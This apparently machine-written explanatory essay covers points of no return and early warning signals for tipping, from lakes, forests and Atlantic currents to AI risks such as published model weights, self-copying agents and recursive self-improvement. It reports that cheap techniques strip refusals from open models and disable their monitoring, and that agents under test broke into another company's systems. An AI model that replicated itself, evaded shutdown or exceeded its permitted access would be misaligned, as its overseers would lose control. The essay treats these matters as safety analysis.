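# Finding the point of no return for dangerous AI capabilities when its location is unknown

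## What is an irreversible threshold, and what can be unknown about it?

An irreversible threshold is a point past which people can no longer undo a harmful change with the means and time they have. Ecologists and climate scientists have studied such points for decades, in lakes that turn murky, forests that give way to savanna and ice sheets that begin to collapse. The same problem now arises for artificial intelligence. Developers expect future models could help people do grave harm, for example by attacking critical infrastructure, and some of that harm might be irreversible once it begins. Nobody knows how capable a model would have to be to help cause irreversible harm.

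The models in question are frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developers and outside bodies test them with capability evaluations, which are sets of tasks that stand in for a dangerous ability. Testers try to get the highest score they can from the model. A developer's safety framework sets out in advance which safeguards each level of ability requires. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind does this under its Frontier Safety Framework. The company defines levels of ability at which misuse could occur, ties them to measurable scores on its evaluations, and adds security and access measures when it finds that a model has the dangerous ability.

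A capability threshold is a level of capability that a developer or a law writes down. The true threshold is the point past which the harm can no longer be undone, regardless of where anyone believes that point is. Saying that a model passes the true threshold means that its release or use takes the world past that point. A model can pass either threshold without passing the other.

Suppose a developer sets its capability threshold at 50 per cent on a test of hacking skill. A model that scores 60 has passed that threshold, but nothing irreversible has happened if models become dangerous only at 80 per cent, or if safeguards keep the skill out of attackers' hands. A model that scores 40 is below the threshold, but an attacker with more time and better tools than the testers may get far more out of it. Shah and colleagues concede that a bad actor may put in much more effort than the developer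 does. Releasing that model could therefore cross the irreversible threshold even though it scored below the developer's. A release could also cross it through an ability for which nobody thought to set a limit.

### Tipping and hysteresis

Why would a harmful change stay in place after its cause has gone? One short equation is enough to show how:

dx/dt = m + x − x³

Here x is the state of some system, m is the pressure on it, and dx/dt is the speed at which the state changes. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions*, a review of tipping in the Earth system, work through the same equation. It helps to think of a lake, with low x for clear water, high x for murky water, and m for the inflow of nutrients relative to some reference level, so that m can be negative. (Real lakes are messier than this, and many of them do not behave this way at all.)

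With m at 0, the lake is at rest (dx/dt = 0) at x = −1, x = 0 and x = 1. The two outer states are stable, so the lake returns to them after a small disturbance. The middle state is unstable, and x falls to −1 if it starts just below 0 and rises to 1 if it starts just above.

As m rises slowly while the lake is clear, the clear state moves up and the watershed moves down. At m = 0.3 they are at −0.79 and −0.34, and at m = 2√3/9, or about 0.385, they meet and vanish. The lake then moves to the only remaining state, the murky one near x = 1.15. This value of m is a tipping point, a level of pressure at which a small further increase moves the system into a different lasting state.

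The lake stays murky if m is lowered back to 0.385, or even to zero, where x settles at 1. It clears only when m reaches −0.385, where the murky state vanishes. Between these two values, the lake can be in either state, depending on its history. This property is called hysteresis, and it means that returning the pressure to its old value does not return the system to its old state. If nobody can get m below −0.2, for example, the change is irreversible in practice, even though the equation allows the lake to recover.

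Tropical forest is a measured example of hysteresis. According to Rocha, Schill and colleagues (2025), in *Regime shifts and transformations in social-ecological systems*, forest turns to savanna when rainfall drops to about 1,500 millimetres a year, but savanna turns back to forest only when it rises to about 2,000. Such pairs of numbers are hard to obtain because proving hysteresis requires tipping a system and then recovering it, which Rocha and colleagues note is impossible and unethical in many real situations. Hysteresis in a model is weaker evidence, because the model includes only the processes its builders put in.

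The point of no return lies some way beyond the tipping point, and how far beyond depends on how much and how quickly people can reduce m. Suppose m rises from 0.3 to 0.4 and stays there. The clear state no longer exists, yet x takes about sixteen time units to creep from −0.79 to 0, and then fewer than two more to reach 1. Until x reaches 0, anyone able to cut m to zero at once could still save the lake, because at m = 0 any x below 0 returns to −1. Someone who could cut m only to 0.3 would have to act before x passed −0.34. In either case, most of the time for rescue passes before the water is visibly turning.

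According to *A Criterion for Safe Overshoot in Coupled Tipping Systems* (Sinet, Delmeire and colleagues, 2026), a small, slow overshoot is safe if its size multiplied by the square of its duration stays below a constant that depends on the system. For the lake equation, that constant is about 2.3. The pressure can peak at 0.01 above the tipping point and stay above it for about fifteen time units without harm. If the peak is four times as high, the safe duration halves. Coral reefs may allow this kind of rescue. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues, 2026) cites them as systems that quick action could still save after they have essentially tipped.

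O'Keeffe and Wieczorek (2019), in *Tipping Phenomena and Points of No Return in Ecosystems*, compare what happens when a pressure on a system rises and stays up with what happens when it rises and comes back down. At "points of return" the system tips only if the pressure stays up, while at "points of no return" it tips either way. They also define a third case, in which the system would have been fine under the raised pressure but tips because the pressure is reversed.

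### Degrees of irreversibility

How far m can come down depends on people and budgets as much as on lakes. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein observes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs one way, so an afternoon of tennis is an afternoon of work lost for good. The word has to mean something narrower to be useful, and he suggests that it marks "a continuum, not a dichotomy". Where a loss falls on that continuum depends on the cost of restoring the earlier state and whether anyone can do it on a timescale that matters. People can often restore developed land, at a price, and even some lost forests, but nobody can bring back the dead.

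*Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2017) counts a loss as irreparable even when something can be done about it, if that is not enough. It notes that outsiders may never know whether what was done was enough.

The cost and time needed to reverse a change depend on who is trying to reverse it. A town can keep its own sewage out of a lake, but it can't control the runoff from farms upstream in another country. If most of the nutrients come from those farms, the lake's murky state is irreversible for the town but reversible for the two countries together. Calling a state "irreversible" is therefore shorthand for saying that particular people can't reverse it by particular means within a particular time.

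Irreversible harms are not necessarily grave. Sunstein notes that losing a wisdom tooth is permanent but calls for no special precautions. Permanence matters more when the harm is large and when people expect to learn more later. Sunstein takes the second point from the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who considered whether to open a virgin redwood forest to logging. Felling the trees can't be undone, while leaving them standing keeps both choices open until people know more about what the forest is worth. Economists call the value of this flexibility option value, and it can be worth paying for.

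The argument does not always favour caution, though. Money spent on pollution controls cannot be recovered either, and a country that gives up fossil fuels may come to rely on nuclear power, which has its own long-lasting hazards. When both options risk irreversible losses, one has to compare the size and likelihood of those losses. Sunstein favours acting early on climate change because of this comparison, not because of irreversibility alone.

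### Four kinds of ignorance

The lake equation is an easy case because we can calculate its tipping point. With real thresholds, people may lack that knowledge in four ways, and a remedy for one kind of ignorance can be useless against another.

People may not know where the threshold is. Researchers have proposed that the Amazon rainforest tips once people have cleared 40 per cent of it, or 25 per cent under the precautionary principle. Rocha and colleagues estimate that people have cleared 20 per cent so far. That is half of the clearing needed to reach the first threshold and four fifths of the clearing needed to reach the second. Researchers in this case agree on what to measure. Some systems fluctuate more as they approach a tipping point, and these early warning signals may narrow the range.

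People may not know whether a threshold exists. Summer sea ice in the Arctic used to be one of the classic examples of a climate tipping point, but some climate scientists now question it because they find no hysteresis, which would mean that the ice returns if the climate cools again. Whether there is a threshold also depends on what counts as the system. The ice might return, but species that died out without it would not, and the ways of life that depended on it might not either.

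Even without a threshold, there can be a danger of tipping. *Renewable Natural Resources, Regime Shift and Hysteresis* (2025) describes models in which a resource, such as a fish stock, has no set tipping point, only a likelihood of tipping that does not rise as the stock grows. Random shocks create a similar risk in the lake. At m = 0 a shock has to move x by 1 to tip the lake, but at m = 0.3 it has to move x by only 0.45, so a run of bad shocks can tip the lake well before m reaches 0.385. Someone who stops at a level that has been safe so far therefore still runs a risk every year.

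People looking for a threshold may be watching the wrong variable. In the ecosystem that O'Keeffe and Wieczorek model, grazing animals thrive when plant growth speeds up slowly, but die out when the same change happens too quickly. In a fast change, the plants outgrow the grazing, and the animals do badly on overgrown vegetation. The danger depends on how quickly the growth rate changes, so a warden looking for a dangerous level of plant growth would not find one. Often several pressures also act together. The threshold is then a line or surface through their combinations, and measuring only one of them will not locate it. For AI, the variable that matters might be a model's skill at some task, or how fast that skill spreads compared with how fast defenders adapt.

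They may also have passed the threshold already. Ten years ago researchers disagreed over whether the West Antarctic ice sheet had a tipping point that it could plausibly reach. Agreement that it does is now much broader, and Rocha and colleagues report that there is some evidence the ice has already crossed it. The detection lag is the time between crossing a threshold and knowing about it. In the lake, it could be most of those sixteen time units.

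A developer that sets a capability threshold may face all four kinds of ignorance at once. Setting the threshold low leaves room for error about where the point of no return lies. It doesn't help if the danger depends on a variable that the test does not measure, or if an earlier model has already done the damage.

### Putting probabilities on a threshold

Uncertainty about a threshold's location can still be expressed as probabilities. If an advance takes ten equal steps, with a threshold in one of them and no reason to favour any step over another, each step has a 10 per cent probability of containing it. These probabilities, assigned before any observation, are called the prior. If four steps pass and nothing happens, the threshold must lie in one of the remaining six, so each of those now has a probability of about 17 per cent. The revised probabilities are called the posterior.

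The hazard rate is the chance that the threshold lies in the next stretch, given that nobody has crossed it so far. In this example it has risen from 10 to 17 per cent, and it would reach 100 per cent by the tenth step.

Now suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that no threshold exists, and each step starts with a 5 per cent chance of containing one. After four quiet steps, the chance that no threshold exists has risen to 62.5 per cent, but the hazard rate for the fifth step has also risen, from 5 to 6.25 per cent. The same safe record correctly lowers the estimated risk of the whole route while raising it for the next step. With a different prior, the risk of the next step might not rise. Someone who began by thinking the early steps were the most dangerous may see the hazard rate fall after passing them. Much of the disagreement over what a safe record proves comes from different choices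 of prior, which the record alone cannot settle.

The arithmetic also holds only if a crossing is detected immediately. If detection lags by two steps, four steps with no sign of a crossing rule out only the first two. If the threshold certainly exists, it must then be at one of the other eight steps. Two of those have already been taken, so the chance that the threshold has been crossed is one in four.

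## Which changes brought about by AI could not be undone?

Anyone putting probabilities on a threshold must first say what change lies beyond it and what has to grow for that change to happen. AI could bring about at least four changes that people might be unable to reverse. A developer could publish a model that turns out to be dangerous. Software agents could copy themselves faster than people shut them down. AI research could start to speed itself up. People could lose skills they have handed over to machines. Tests of what a model can do are directly relevant to some of these changes but barely relevant to others.

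### Publishing a model

A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Many developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish the weights so that anyone can study and adapt the model. Undoing publication would mean finding and deleting every copy, including copies on machines that only their owners know about.

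A developer that keeps its model's weights private can still correct mistakes after release. If users find a jailbreak (a way round the model's safeguards), the developer can block it, close accounts or withdraw the model. None of this works once the weights are public. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, draws on two years of government tests of more than 30 models. The institute found that basic, cheap techniques remove a public model's trained refusal of harmful requests, and that users can switch off any monitoring software supplied with it. Leaving harmful material out of the training data might stop a model from learning a dangerous skill, but it is unclear how well this works in practice.

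The irreversible act therefore has a known date, but it is unknown how capable a model must be for its publication to do grave harm. What people can get out of the model also keeps changing after that date, because users build better scaffolds, which are programs around a model that let it use tools and break up long tasks. In late 2024, the best outside scaffolds raised success on SWE-bench, a test of software engineering, by almost 40 per cent over the best model with only a basic scaffold. A model could be harmless when released and dangerous a year later with the same weights. To know whether a release crosses the true threshold, its developer would have to predict what other people will manage to do with it.

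Keeping the weights private would probably not prevent the harm for long. The institute estimates that the best public models trail the leading private ones by four to eight months, and the cost of building a model of any given ability has fallen quickly. A single release therefore mostly gives everyone the ability sooner. Waiting can still help, because it gives defenders time to prepare. If the danger is a model that finds flaws in software, a few months may be enough to repair many of the flaws, so that the weights do less harm once released, even though nobody can recall them. A few months help little if preparing takes a decade.

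### Agents that copy themselves

An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser, to carry out tasks over many steps. Suppose an agent rents a computer and copies itself onto it, and its copies do the same. Whether people can stop the spread depends on how quickly they shut copies down compared with how quickly the copies make new ones. If each copy makes a new one every ten days on average, and people shut each copy down after eight, a copy makes an average of 0.8 others in its lifetime and the population shrinks. If people take twelve days, it makes 1.2 and the population grows. The reproduction factor is the average number of further events that one event causes. A chain of events dies out when the factor is below 1 and can sustain itself when it is above 1.

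Very little may separate the two cases. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a web page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book on the dangers of superintelligence, gives the example of nuclear fission. As people add uranium, the number of neutrons each neutron releases rises smoothly from just below one to just above one. The physics of each collision stays the same, but the reaction goes from petering out to running away.

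The critical variable for self-copying agents is the reproduction factor, which depends only partly on the model's ability, so a test of the model alone can't locate the threshold. A more capable model might copy itself every five days instead of every ten, raising the factor. Companies that rent out computers might also check their customers more carefully, which would lower the factor with no change in the model.

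To undo the spread, defenders must push the factor below 1 and hold it there. Suppose 10,000 copies are running when defenders get the factor down to 0.8. The number then falls by a fifth each generation, so the expected number of copies drops below one after 42 generations, or about fourteen months if a generation lasts ten days. At a factor of 0.5, it takes less than five months. Throughout that time, the remaining copies can do damage, and one that finds a better hiding place could restart the growth.

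The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench measures the skills an agent would need to replicate itself. Its 20 evaluations test whether a model can obtain weights and computing power, copy a model onto that computing power and stay there. In one task, the agent has to pass a financial service's identity checks, and in another it has to buy computing power from a cloud company. On 11 of the evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time.

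Models did best at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and keep their access. A real agent would have to complete every stage in turn without anyone noticing. If it had a 60 per cent chance of success at each of four independent stages, it would get through all of them only 13 per cent of the time. But it could keep trying, and if someone had already published its weights, it would not need to steal them.

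The tasks are also simpler than their real counterparts. The UK AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate itself in the real world, or that it would try. The institute had seen no model attempt self-replication unprompted. But its tests covered models released up to October 2025, and were done before OpenAI agents under test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, in July 2026.

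### AI research that speeds up AI research

Improvements in AI can also form a chain. Suppose that an improvement makes models better at research, which leads to a further improvement k times as large, where k is the reproduction factor. That one leads to another, k times as large again, and so on. If k is below 1, the total effect is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

At k = 0.5 the total is twice the original improvement, at k = 0.9 it is ten times, and at k = 0.99 a hundred times. When k reaches 1, the sum grows without limit. Errors in measuring k matter more as k approaches 1. If k is measured at 0.9 but could be off by 0.05, the total could be anywhere from about 7 to 20 times the original improvement. This uncertainty also makes it hard to predict when k will reach 1.

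Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether progress in AI could keep accelerating with no growth in the number of researchers or chips. They multiply three quantities:

- how much more capable models become when algorithms become more efficient, meaning that they need less computing power for the same result;
- how much more research gets done when models become more capable;
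- how much more efficient algorithms become when more research gets done.

If the product exceeds 1, the acceleration sustains itself. The product is in effect k, since it is the further gain in efficiency that a 1 per cent gain leads to.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. They estimate that a 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds 0.065 points to the index. They also assume that research effort and efficiency have both been tripling each year, so that 1 per cent more research produces about 1 per cent more efficiency. For k to reach 1, a gain of 0.065 points must therefore raise research effort by 1 per cent, or about 15 per cent for each whole point.

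The actual return seems to be lower. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its first coding agent in February 2025, and its later model Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a survey, the company's engineers estimated that Claude had made them four times as productive. That is a gain of 9 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues do not calculate k from this, but it implies a k of just under 0.6 and a total effect of a little over two.

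This estimate could be well off in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues think that the fourfold gain is very likely too high, and if the true gain is twofold, k falls to about 0.3. But they also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency has been growing tenfold a year. Putting that into their formula in place of the threefold growth, and leaving everything else alone, raises k to about 1.2. The acceleration would then already be sustaining itself. (Research effort has probably been growing faster than they assume as well, which would pull k back down.)

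The 9 per cent is also an average, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the return on each point is rising. In *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), a note from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, two of the authors call their calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Developers' own figures look more dramatic. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. An OpenAI chart reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily spending on agents rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. These figures measure how much researchers use AI and how much code they produce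 with it, so they would rise even if most of the extra code did little to improve the next model.

Anthropic has also compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers. Its 2025 models did better half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. This comparison is closer to what k depends on, though choosing well between options is only one part of research.

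An outside test, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, gives a more modest picture. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants had made the training 33 times faster over 82 steps. METR gave six AI models an already highly optimised version from March 2026 and a budget of up to $10,000. The models made only small contributions, possibly because the easy gains had already been made. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples, and starts from the common observation that agents take the low-hanging fruit. Such agents would bring a burst of progress and then a slowdown.

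For similar reasons, k could rise above 1 for a while and then fall back. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI improves that process until it needs no computing power, training as a whole becomes only twice as efficient, and further progress has to wait for people to improve the other process. Shortages of data, or of chips for experiments, could slow progress in the same way.

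If Anyone Builds It warns that AI capabilities might jump suddenly. Human brains have much the same parts as chimpanzee brains and are three or four times as large, yet only humans have gone to the moon. A modest increase in scale or the addition of a single missing ability, such as long-term memory, might cause a similar jump in AI, and nobody knows which. A value of k measured today would then be a poor guide to the next model. The comparison is a good reason to take sudden jumps seriously, but we can't estimate how likely they are from one case in evolution.

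Passing k = 1 would not in itself be irreversible, because people could stop the research as long as they could switch off the computers. They couldn't unlearn what it had already found, though, and a rival who knew it too might carry on. The point of no return would come when people could no longer stop the process in the time they had. Cunningham and colleagues note that sudden gains in ability leave less time to put safeguards in place, and Anthropic acknowledges in *When AI builds itself* that models able to build their own successors might make a loss of human control more likely. How soon that point came would depend on the models' ability and on how many chips and how much freedom people had given them.

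### Losing the skills to do without AI

People lose skills that they stop using, and this can happen without any one model or release being to blame. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, describe the process with two equations:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD²(1 − D)

H is human skill on a scale from 0 to 1, D is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI, and K is the AI's ability on the same scale. In the first equation, people learn from the tasks they still do and lose skill through the ones they delegate, at rates set by α and β. Learning is slow for people who know very little, but the small number ε lets them start from nothing. In the second equation, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when others around them delegate. γ and δ set the strength of these two effects.

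Like the lake, this system has two stable states when K is below 1. In one, people delegate nothing and keep all their skill, and in the other, they delegate everything and have none left.

Park and colleagues then simulate 100 people over 200 steps, with some random variation. Average skill ends above 0.8 if K is below 0.8, but falls to 0.59 if K is 0.85, to 0.16 if K is 0.9 and to less than 0.05 if K is 0.95. They define the critical value K* as the point where skill falls most steeply, and put it at about 0.85, or between 0.82 and 0.92 under other assumptions. Paradoxically, a better AI leaves people less skilled, much as richer food for prey can destabilise populations of predators and prey.

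K* comes from the simulation, not from the equations, which tip only at K = 1. In the simulation, random variation pushes people out of the skilled state early, just as a run of bad shocks can tip the lake early. The value of K* may also depend heavily on where the simulation starts. The simulated people begin with a skill of about 0.8 and delegate more when the AI is better than they are, so it is not surprising that the collapse starts a little above 0.8.

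Park and colleagues fit the model to several studies of people who had relied on a tool and then had to work without it. Students who had used GPT-4 freely scored 17 per cent lower in an exam than students who had not. Endoscopists who had worked with AI for 12 weeks detected a type of bowel growth 21 per cent less often once the AI was removed. Among airline pilots used to flying on autopilot, 38 per cent failed basic tests of awareness. For each study, Park and colleagues choose the forgetting rate that reproduces the observed decline. They acknowledge that the good fit is not evidence for the model, because one adjustable number can always match one measurement.

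Park and colleagues also use mathematics scores from PISA, an international test of school pupils, for 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. Their three-parameter model, with internet access standing in for delegation, accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in 102 scores. But they fitted it to scores they already had, and much besides internet access changed in schools over those two decades. They mention curriculum reforms and the pandemic, and accept that they can't establish the cause. A plain exponential decline fits slightly better, although it needs 16 parameters. Their own count of three is probably too low, because the model has to start each country from that country's first score, and they do not seem to count those starting scores.

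A more basic problem is that this fit uses only the first equation. It takes the amount of delegation from the internet figures and doesn't use K. Any threshold in K depends on the second equation, so the school scores can't support it however well the curve fits. Park and colleagues say the evidence supports their rates of forgetting but not the threshold, and they call K* a hypothesis.

If the threshold K* were right, AI would have passed it some time ago. Park and colleagues measure AI capability, K, by dividing a model's scores on four professional tests by those of human experts. This gives 0.57 for GPT-3.5, 0.86 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 in April 2025. Either people's skills are now collapsing unnoticed, or the tests overstate what models can do at work, or there is no such threshold. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same people for years and then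 take the AI away, because the model behind K* predicts that people who have lost enough skill will barely recover.

Park and colleagues probably exaggerate how permanent the loss of skill would be. They write that people with no skill would need about 2,000 time units to get halfway back, even if everyone stopped using AI. They seem to have assumed that people keep learning at the slow initial rate, but in the equation people learn faster as their skill returns. Solving the equation gives about 92 time units, and in their own sensitivity analysis recovery takes 78.

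The larger obstacle is that people with little skill and a capable AI keep delegating, so they never start relearning. Undoing the loss would require them to go without AI long enough to relearn the skill, which would be much easier while some teachers still had it. The threshold therefore depends more on how much people use AI than on how capable any model is. Calculators outdo people at arithmetic, but Park and colleagues regard them as safe because arithmetic is a small part of what people do.

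Preventing the loss of skill may be easier than reversing it. In the simulation, with K at 0.9, requiring people to do a fifth of their tasks without AI raises their final skill by 92 per cent, but only from 0.16 to 0.31. They have to do two fifths of their tasks unaided to keep it just above 0.5. How people use AI may matter as much as how often they use it. Students who got hints from GPT-4 instead of answers did no worse in the later exam than students who had practised without it.

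### One decisive event, or many small ones

People could become unable to take back control from AI through a slow loss of skill or through a machine's sudden seizure of power. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) describe both possibilities in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. On the decisive view, a powerful system takes over quickly and openly. On the accumulative view, which they associate with Kasirzadeh and with Kulveit and colleagues, weaknesses build up over years as society comes to depend on AI, until some trigger makes the loss of control complete.

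Which view is right affects where people should look for the threshold. If the catastrophe is decisive, the threshold lies in the ability of a particular model, and testing each model before release could in principle find it. If it is accumulative, every model might pass its test even though their combined use takes the world past the point of no return. A slow process leaves more time to notice the danger and change course, but each step may benefit the people who take it, and by the time the danger is plain they may depend on the AI systems they would have to give up.

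The two views may be less opposed than they seem. As nutrients build up in the lake, the water stays clear, but a smaller shock is enough to turn it murky. Someone who arrived on the day of the shock would see one decisive event and miss the long accumulation that years of nutrient measurements would have shown.

The same could happen with AI. The staff who shut down rogue agents could come to rely on AI tools and forget how to work without them. If the tools then failed, the average time to shut down a copy might rise from eight days to twelve, which would raise the reproduction factor from 0.8 to 1.2 without changing the agent's test results.

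## Does a system give warning before it tips?

Many systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point, which researchers call critical slowing down. After a storm stirs up a little mud in the lake, the water clears at a rate of 3x² − 1, where x is the clear state at nutrient inflow m. This rate falls from 2 at m = 0 to 0.86 at m = 0.3 and 0.19 at m = 0.38, and it reaches zero at the tipping point. Someone who could measure this slowing might learn that a tipping point was close without crossing it.

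### Measuring the recovery rate

Nobody has to disturb the lake on purpose, because the weather does so all the time. Let x now stand for the lake's distance from its resting state. As long as the disturbances are small,

dx = −λx dt + σ dW

Here λ is the recovery rate, dt is a short stretch of time, and σ dW is the random shock during that time, with σ setting the size of the shocks. The first term pulls x back towards zero, and the second keeps knocking it away.

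The variance of x is its average squared distance from zero. In each unit of time the shocks add σ² to the variance, while recovery removes 2λ times whatever variance there is. These balance when

variance = σ²/2λ

The lag-one autocorrelation is the correlation between one reading and the next, taken a time Δt later. Between the two readings, a disturbance shrinks by a factor of e^(−λΔt). The new shocks have nothing to do with the old ones, so

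autocorrelation = e^(−λΔt)

Suppose λ falls from 1.0 to 0.1 and the readings are one time unit apart. The autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.90, and the variance rises tenfold, from 0.5σ² to 5σ². An observer can calculate both of these early warning signals from ordinary fluctuations without knowing what drives the system. Having both is best because bigger shocks also raise the variance. Shocks about three times as large would raise it tenfold with no change in λ, but would leave the autocorrelation at 0.37.

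Both signals need a long record. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, give an approximation for the standard error of the estimated variance. Divided by the variance, it is √(2/(λT)) for a record of length T. With T = 50, the standard error is 20 per cent of the variance when λ is 1 and 63 per cent when λ is 0.1. Fluctuations slow as the tipping point gets closer, so a record of the same length contains fewer independent readings and the estimate gets worse.

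Seeing λ fall is also easier than working out where it will reach zero. A straight line through the lake's recovery rates at m = 0 and m = 0.3 reaches zero at m = 0.52, but the lake tips at 0.385. Anyone who trusted that line would tip the lake while thinking they were well short of the tipping point. For this kind of tipping point, the square of λ falls in a roughly straight line, and extrapolating the square gives 0.37, which is close and errs slightly on the safe side. Other kinds of tipping point follow other curves. *Predicting tipping points* (Lohmann, 2026) points to simple models of Atlantic currents in which λ itself falls in a straight line. To extrapolate safely, one has to know which kind of tipping point lies ahead.

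### Yeast in the laboratory

*Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point Leading to Population Collapse* (Dai, Vorselen and colleagues, 2012) describes one of the clearest demonstrations of critical slowing down. The researchers grew populations of baker's yeast on a sugar that the cells break down outside their walls. The cells share the products, so a dense population feeds itself well and a sparse one struggles. Each day the researchers diluted each population by moving a small part of it into fresh food. Heavier dilution put the yeast under more stress, and beyond a certain dilution the populations collapsed.

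The researchers located the tipping point and then compared populations at different distances from it. Fluctuations in population density were larger and lasted longer in populations closer to the tipping point, as the equations predict.

This is strong evidence that critical slowing down happens in living things. But the experiment had advantages that are rare outside a laboratory. Dai and colleagues could let populations die to find the tipping point, run many copies of the same population, and hold the stress steady while they measured. Field ecologists usually have one ecosystem and a short record. Hastings and colleagues note that, for this reason, most research on ecological tipping points relies on models. They also cite a large analysis of field data that could rarely detect thresholds in how ecosystems responded to pressure.

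### A date for the Atlantic

The best-known dispute about early warning signals concerns the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries warm water north near the surface and cold water south at depth. If it collapsed, the climate around the North Atlantic would change severely. Instruments have measured it continuously only since 2004, and that record is far too short. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen therefore used the surface temperature of part of the northern North Atlantic from 1870 to 2020 as a stand-in, and subtracted twice the global average to remove the effect of global warming.

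They calculated the variance and autocorrelation in a 50-year window sliding along the record. From about 1970, both were higher than normal fluctuations would explain. They then assumed that the pressure on the currents had been rising steadily, so the square of the recovery rate would fall in a straight line. In the best fit, the line starts to fall in 1924 and reaches zero in 2057. A second method put that date at 2065, with a 95 per cent range of 2037 to 2109.

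That range allows for random error but assumes the model and the data are correct, and one step in preparing the data can move the estimate by 58 years. When Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen subtracted the global average once instead of twice, the estimate moved to 2123, outside the original range, and the new range ran to 2288. They prefer subtracting it twice because that agrees better with more direct estimates of the currents.

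The warning would be fairly short even if the model were right. By their calculation, a 50-year record can't reliably show a rise in variance until the pressure has covered more than half the distance to the tipping point. Close to the tipping point, a chance shock will probably tip the currents before the pressure reaches it. On the 133-year course they fitted, the signal is usable from about 60 to about 20 years before the tipping point.

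In *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, Ben Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024) argue that nobody can predict the tipping date from such records, even if the tipping point exists and is getting closer. One of their concerns is that coverage of the ocean has changed over time and researchers fill the gaps in different ways. A gap filled with smoothed values fluctuates less than the real sea, so if the early decades have more gaps, the variance will seem to rise even if the currents haven't changed.

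Detecting a warning might take centuries of data. *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse* (Boulton, Allison and Lenton, 2014) reports signals up to 250 years before the currents collapsed in a full climate model, but those signals came after about 550 years of monitoring. The temperature record that Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen used covers 150 years.

It is also unclear what to monitor. Lohmann reports that in several models the strength of the circulation, the obvious choice, gives no early warning. Slowing down happens only in some combinations of variables, so a measurement that misses them will miss the signal. Researchers who searched a simulated collapse for places where variability rose found about as many where it fell. With so many places to choose from, some will look like a warning by chance.

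One response is to look for a signal with a physical connection to the collapse. In *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, Van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024) simulated a collapse and found that the statistical signals depended on the period they analysed. They propose monitoring how much fresh water the currents carry across the southern edge of the Atlantic, which reached a minimum before the simulated collapse. In *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse*, Van Westen and Dijkstra (2026) add another candidate, a 219-kilometre northward jump of the Gulf Stream that took place within two years, a few decades before their simulated collapse. Satellites have recorded a northward drift since 1993, but not a jump. Such signals are easier to interpret than a rise in variance, but relying on them assumes that the real ocean would collapse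 the way the simulated one did.

The Atlantic overturning circulation might not collapse that way, or at all. Baker, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes*, tested 34 climate models under extreme greenhouse warming or extreme inflows of fresh water. The currents weakened but did not completely collapse in any of them, because winds over the Southern Ocean kept drawing deep water up. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reversible Atlantic overturning despite continued Greenland ice sheet melt*, warmed one model by up to 10 degrees and then cooled it. The currents became weak enough to meet the usual definitions of collapse, but they recovered promptly as the climate cooled, so that model has no tipping point that an early warning signal could precede.

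Researchers still disagree even about the past, as the conclusions in two recent titles show: *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) and *Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre* (2026). Any single predicted date, including 2057, deserves little weight. This doesn't mean a collapse is far away, because the same errors could make a predicted date too early or too late.

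### Tipping with no warning

The yeast and Atlantic studies both look for a tipping point that a system approaches slowly, under growing pressure. Systems can also tip because of noise, or because conditions change too quickly.

In noise-induced tipping, a run of random shocks pushes the system out of a state that is still stable. Suppose the lake stays at m = 0.3 with shocks of size σ = 0.1. Its recovery rate is constant, so neither the variance nor the autocorrelation trends upward to give warning. By the standard formula for small shocks, which Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen also use, the lake will still tip after about 1,300 time units on average. If m stays at 0.35 instead, the average wait is about 50, again without a trend beforehand.

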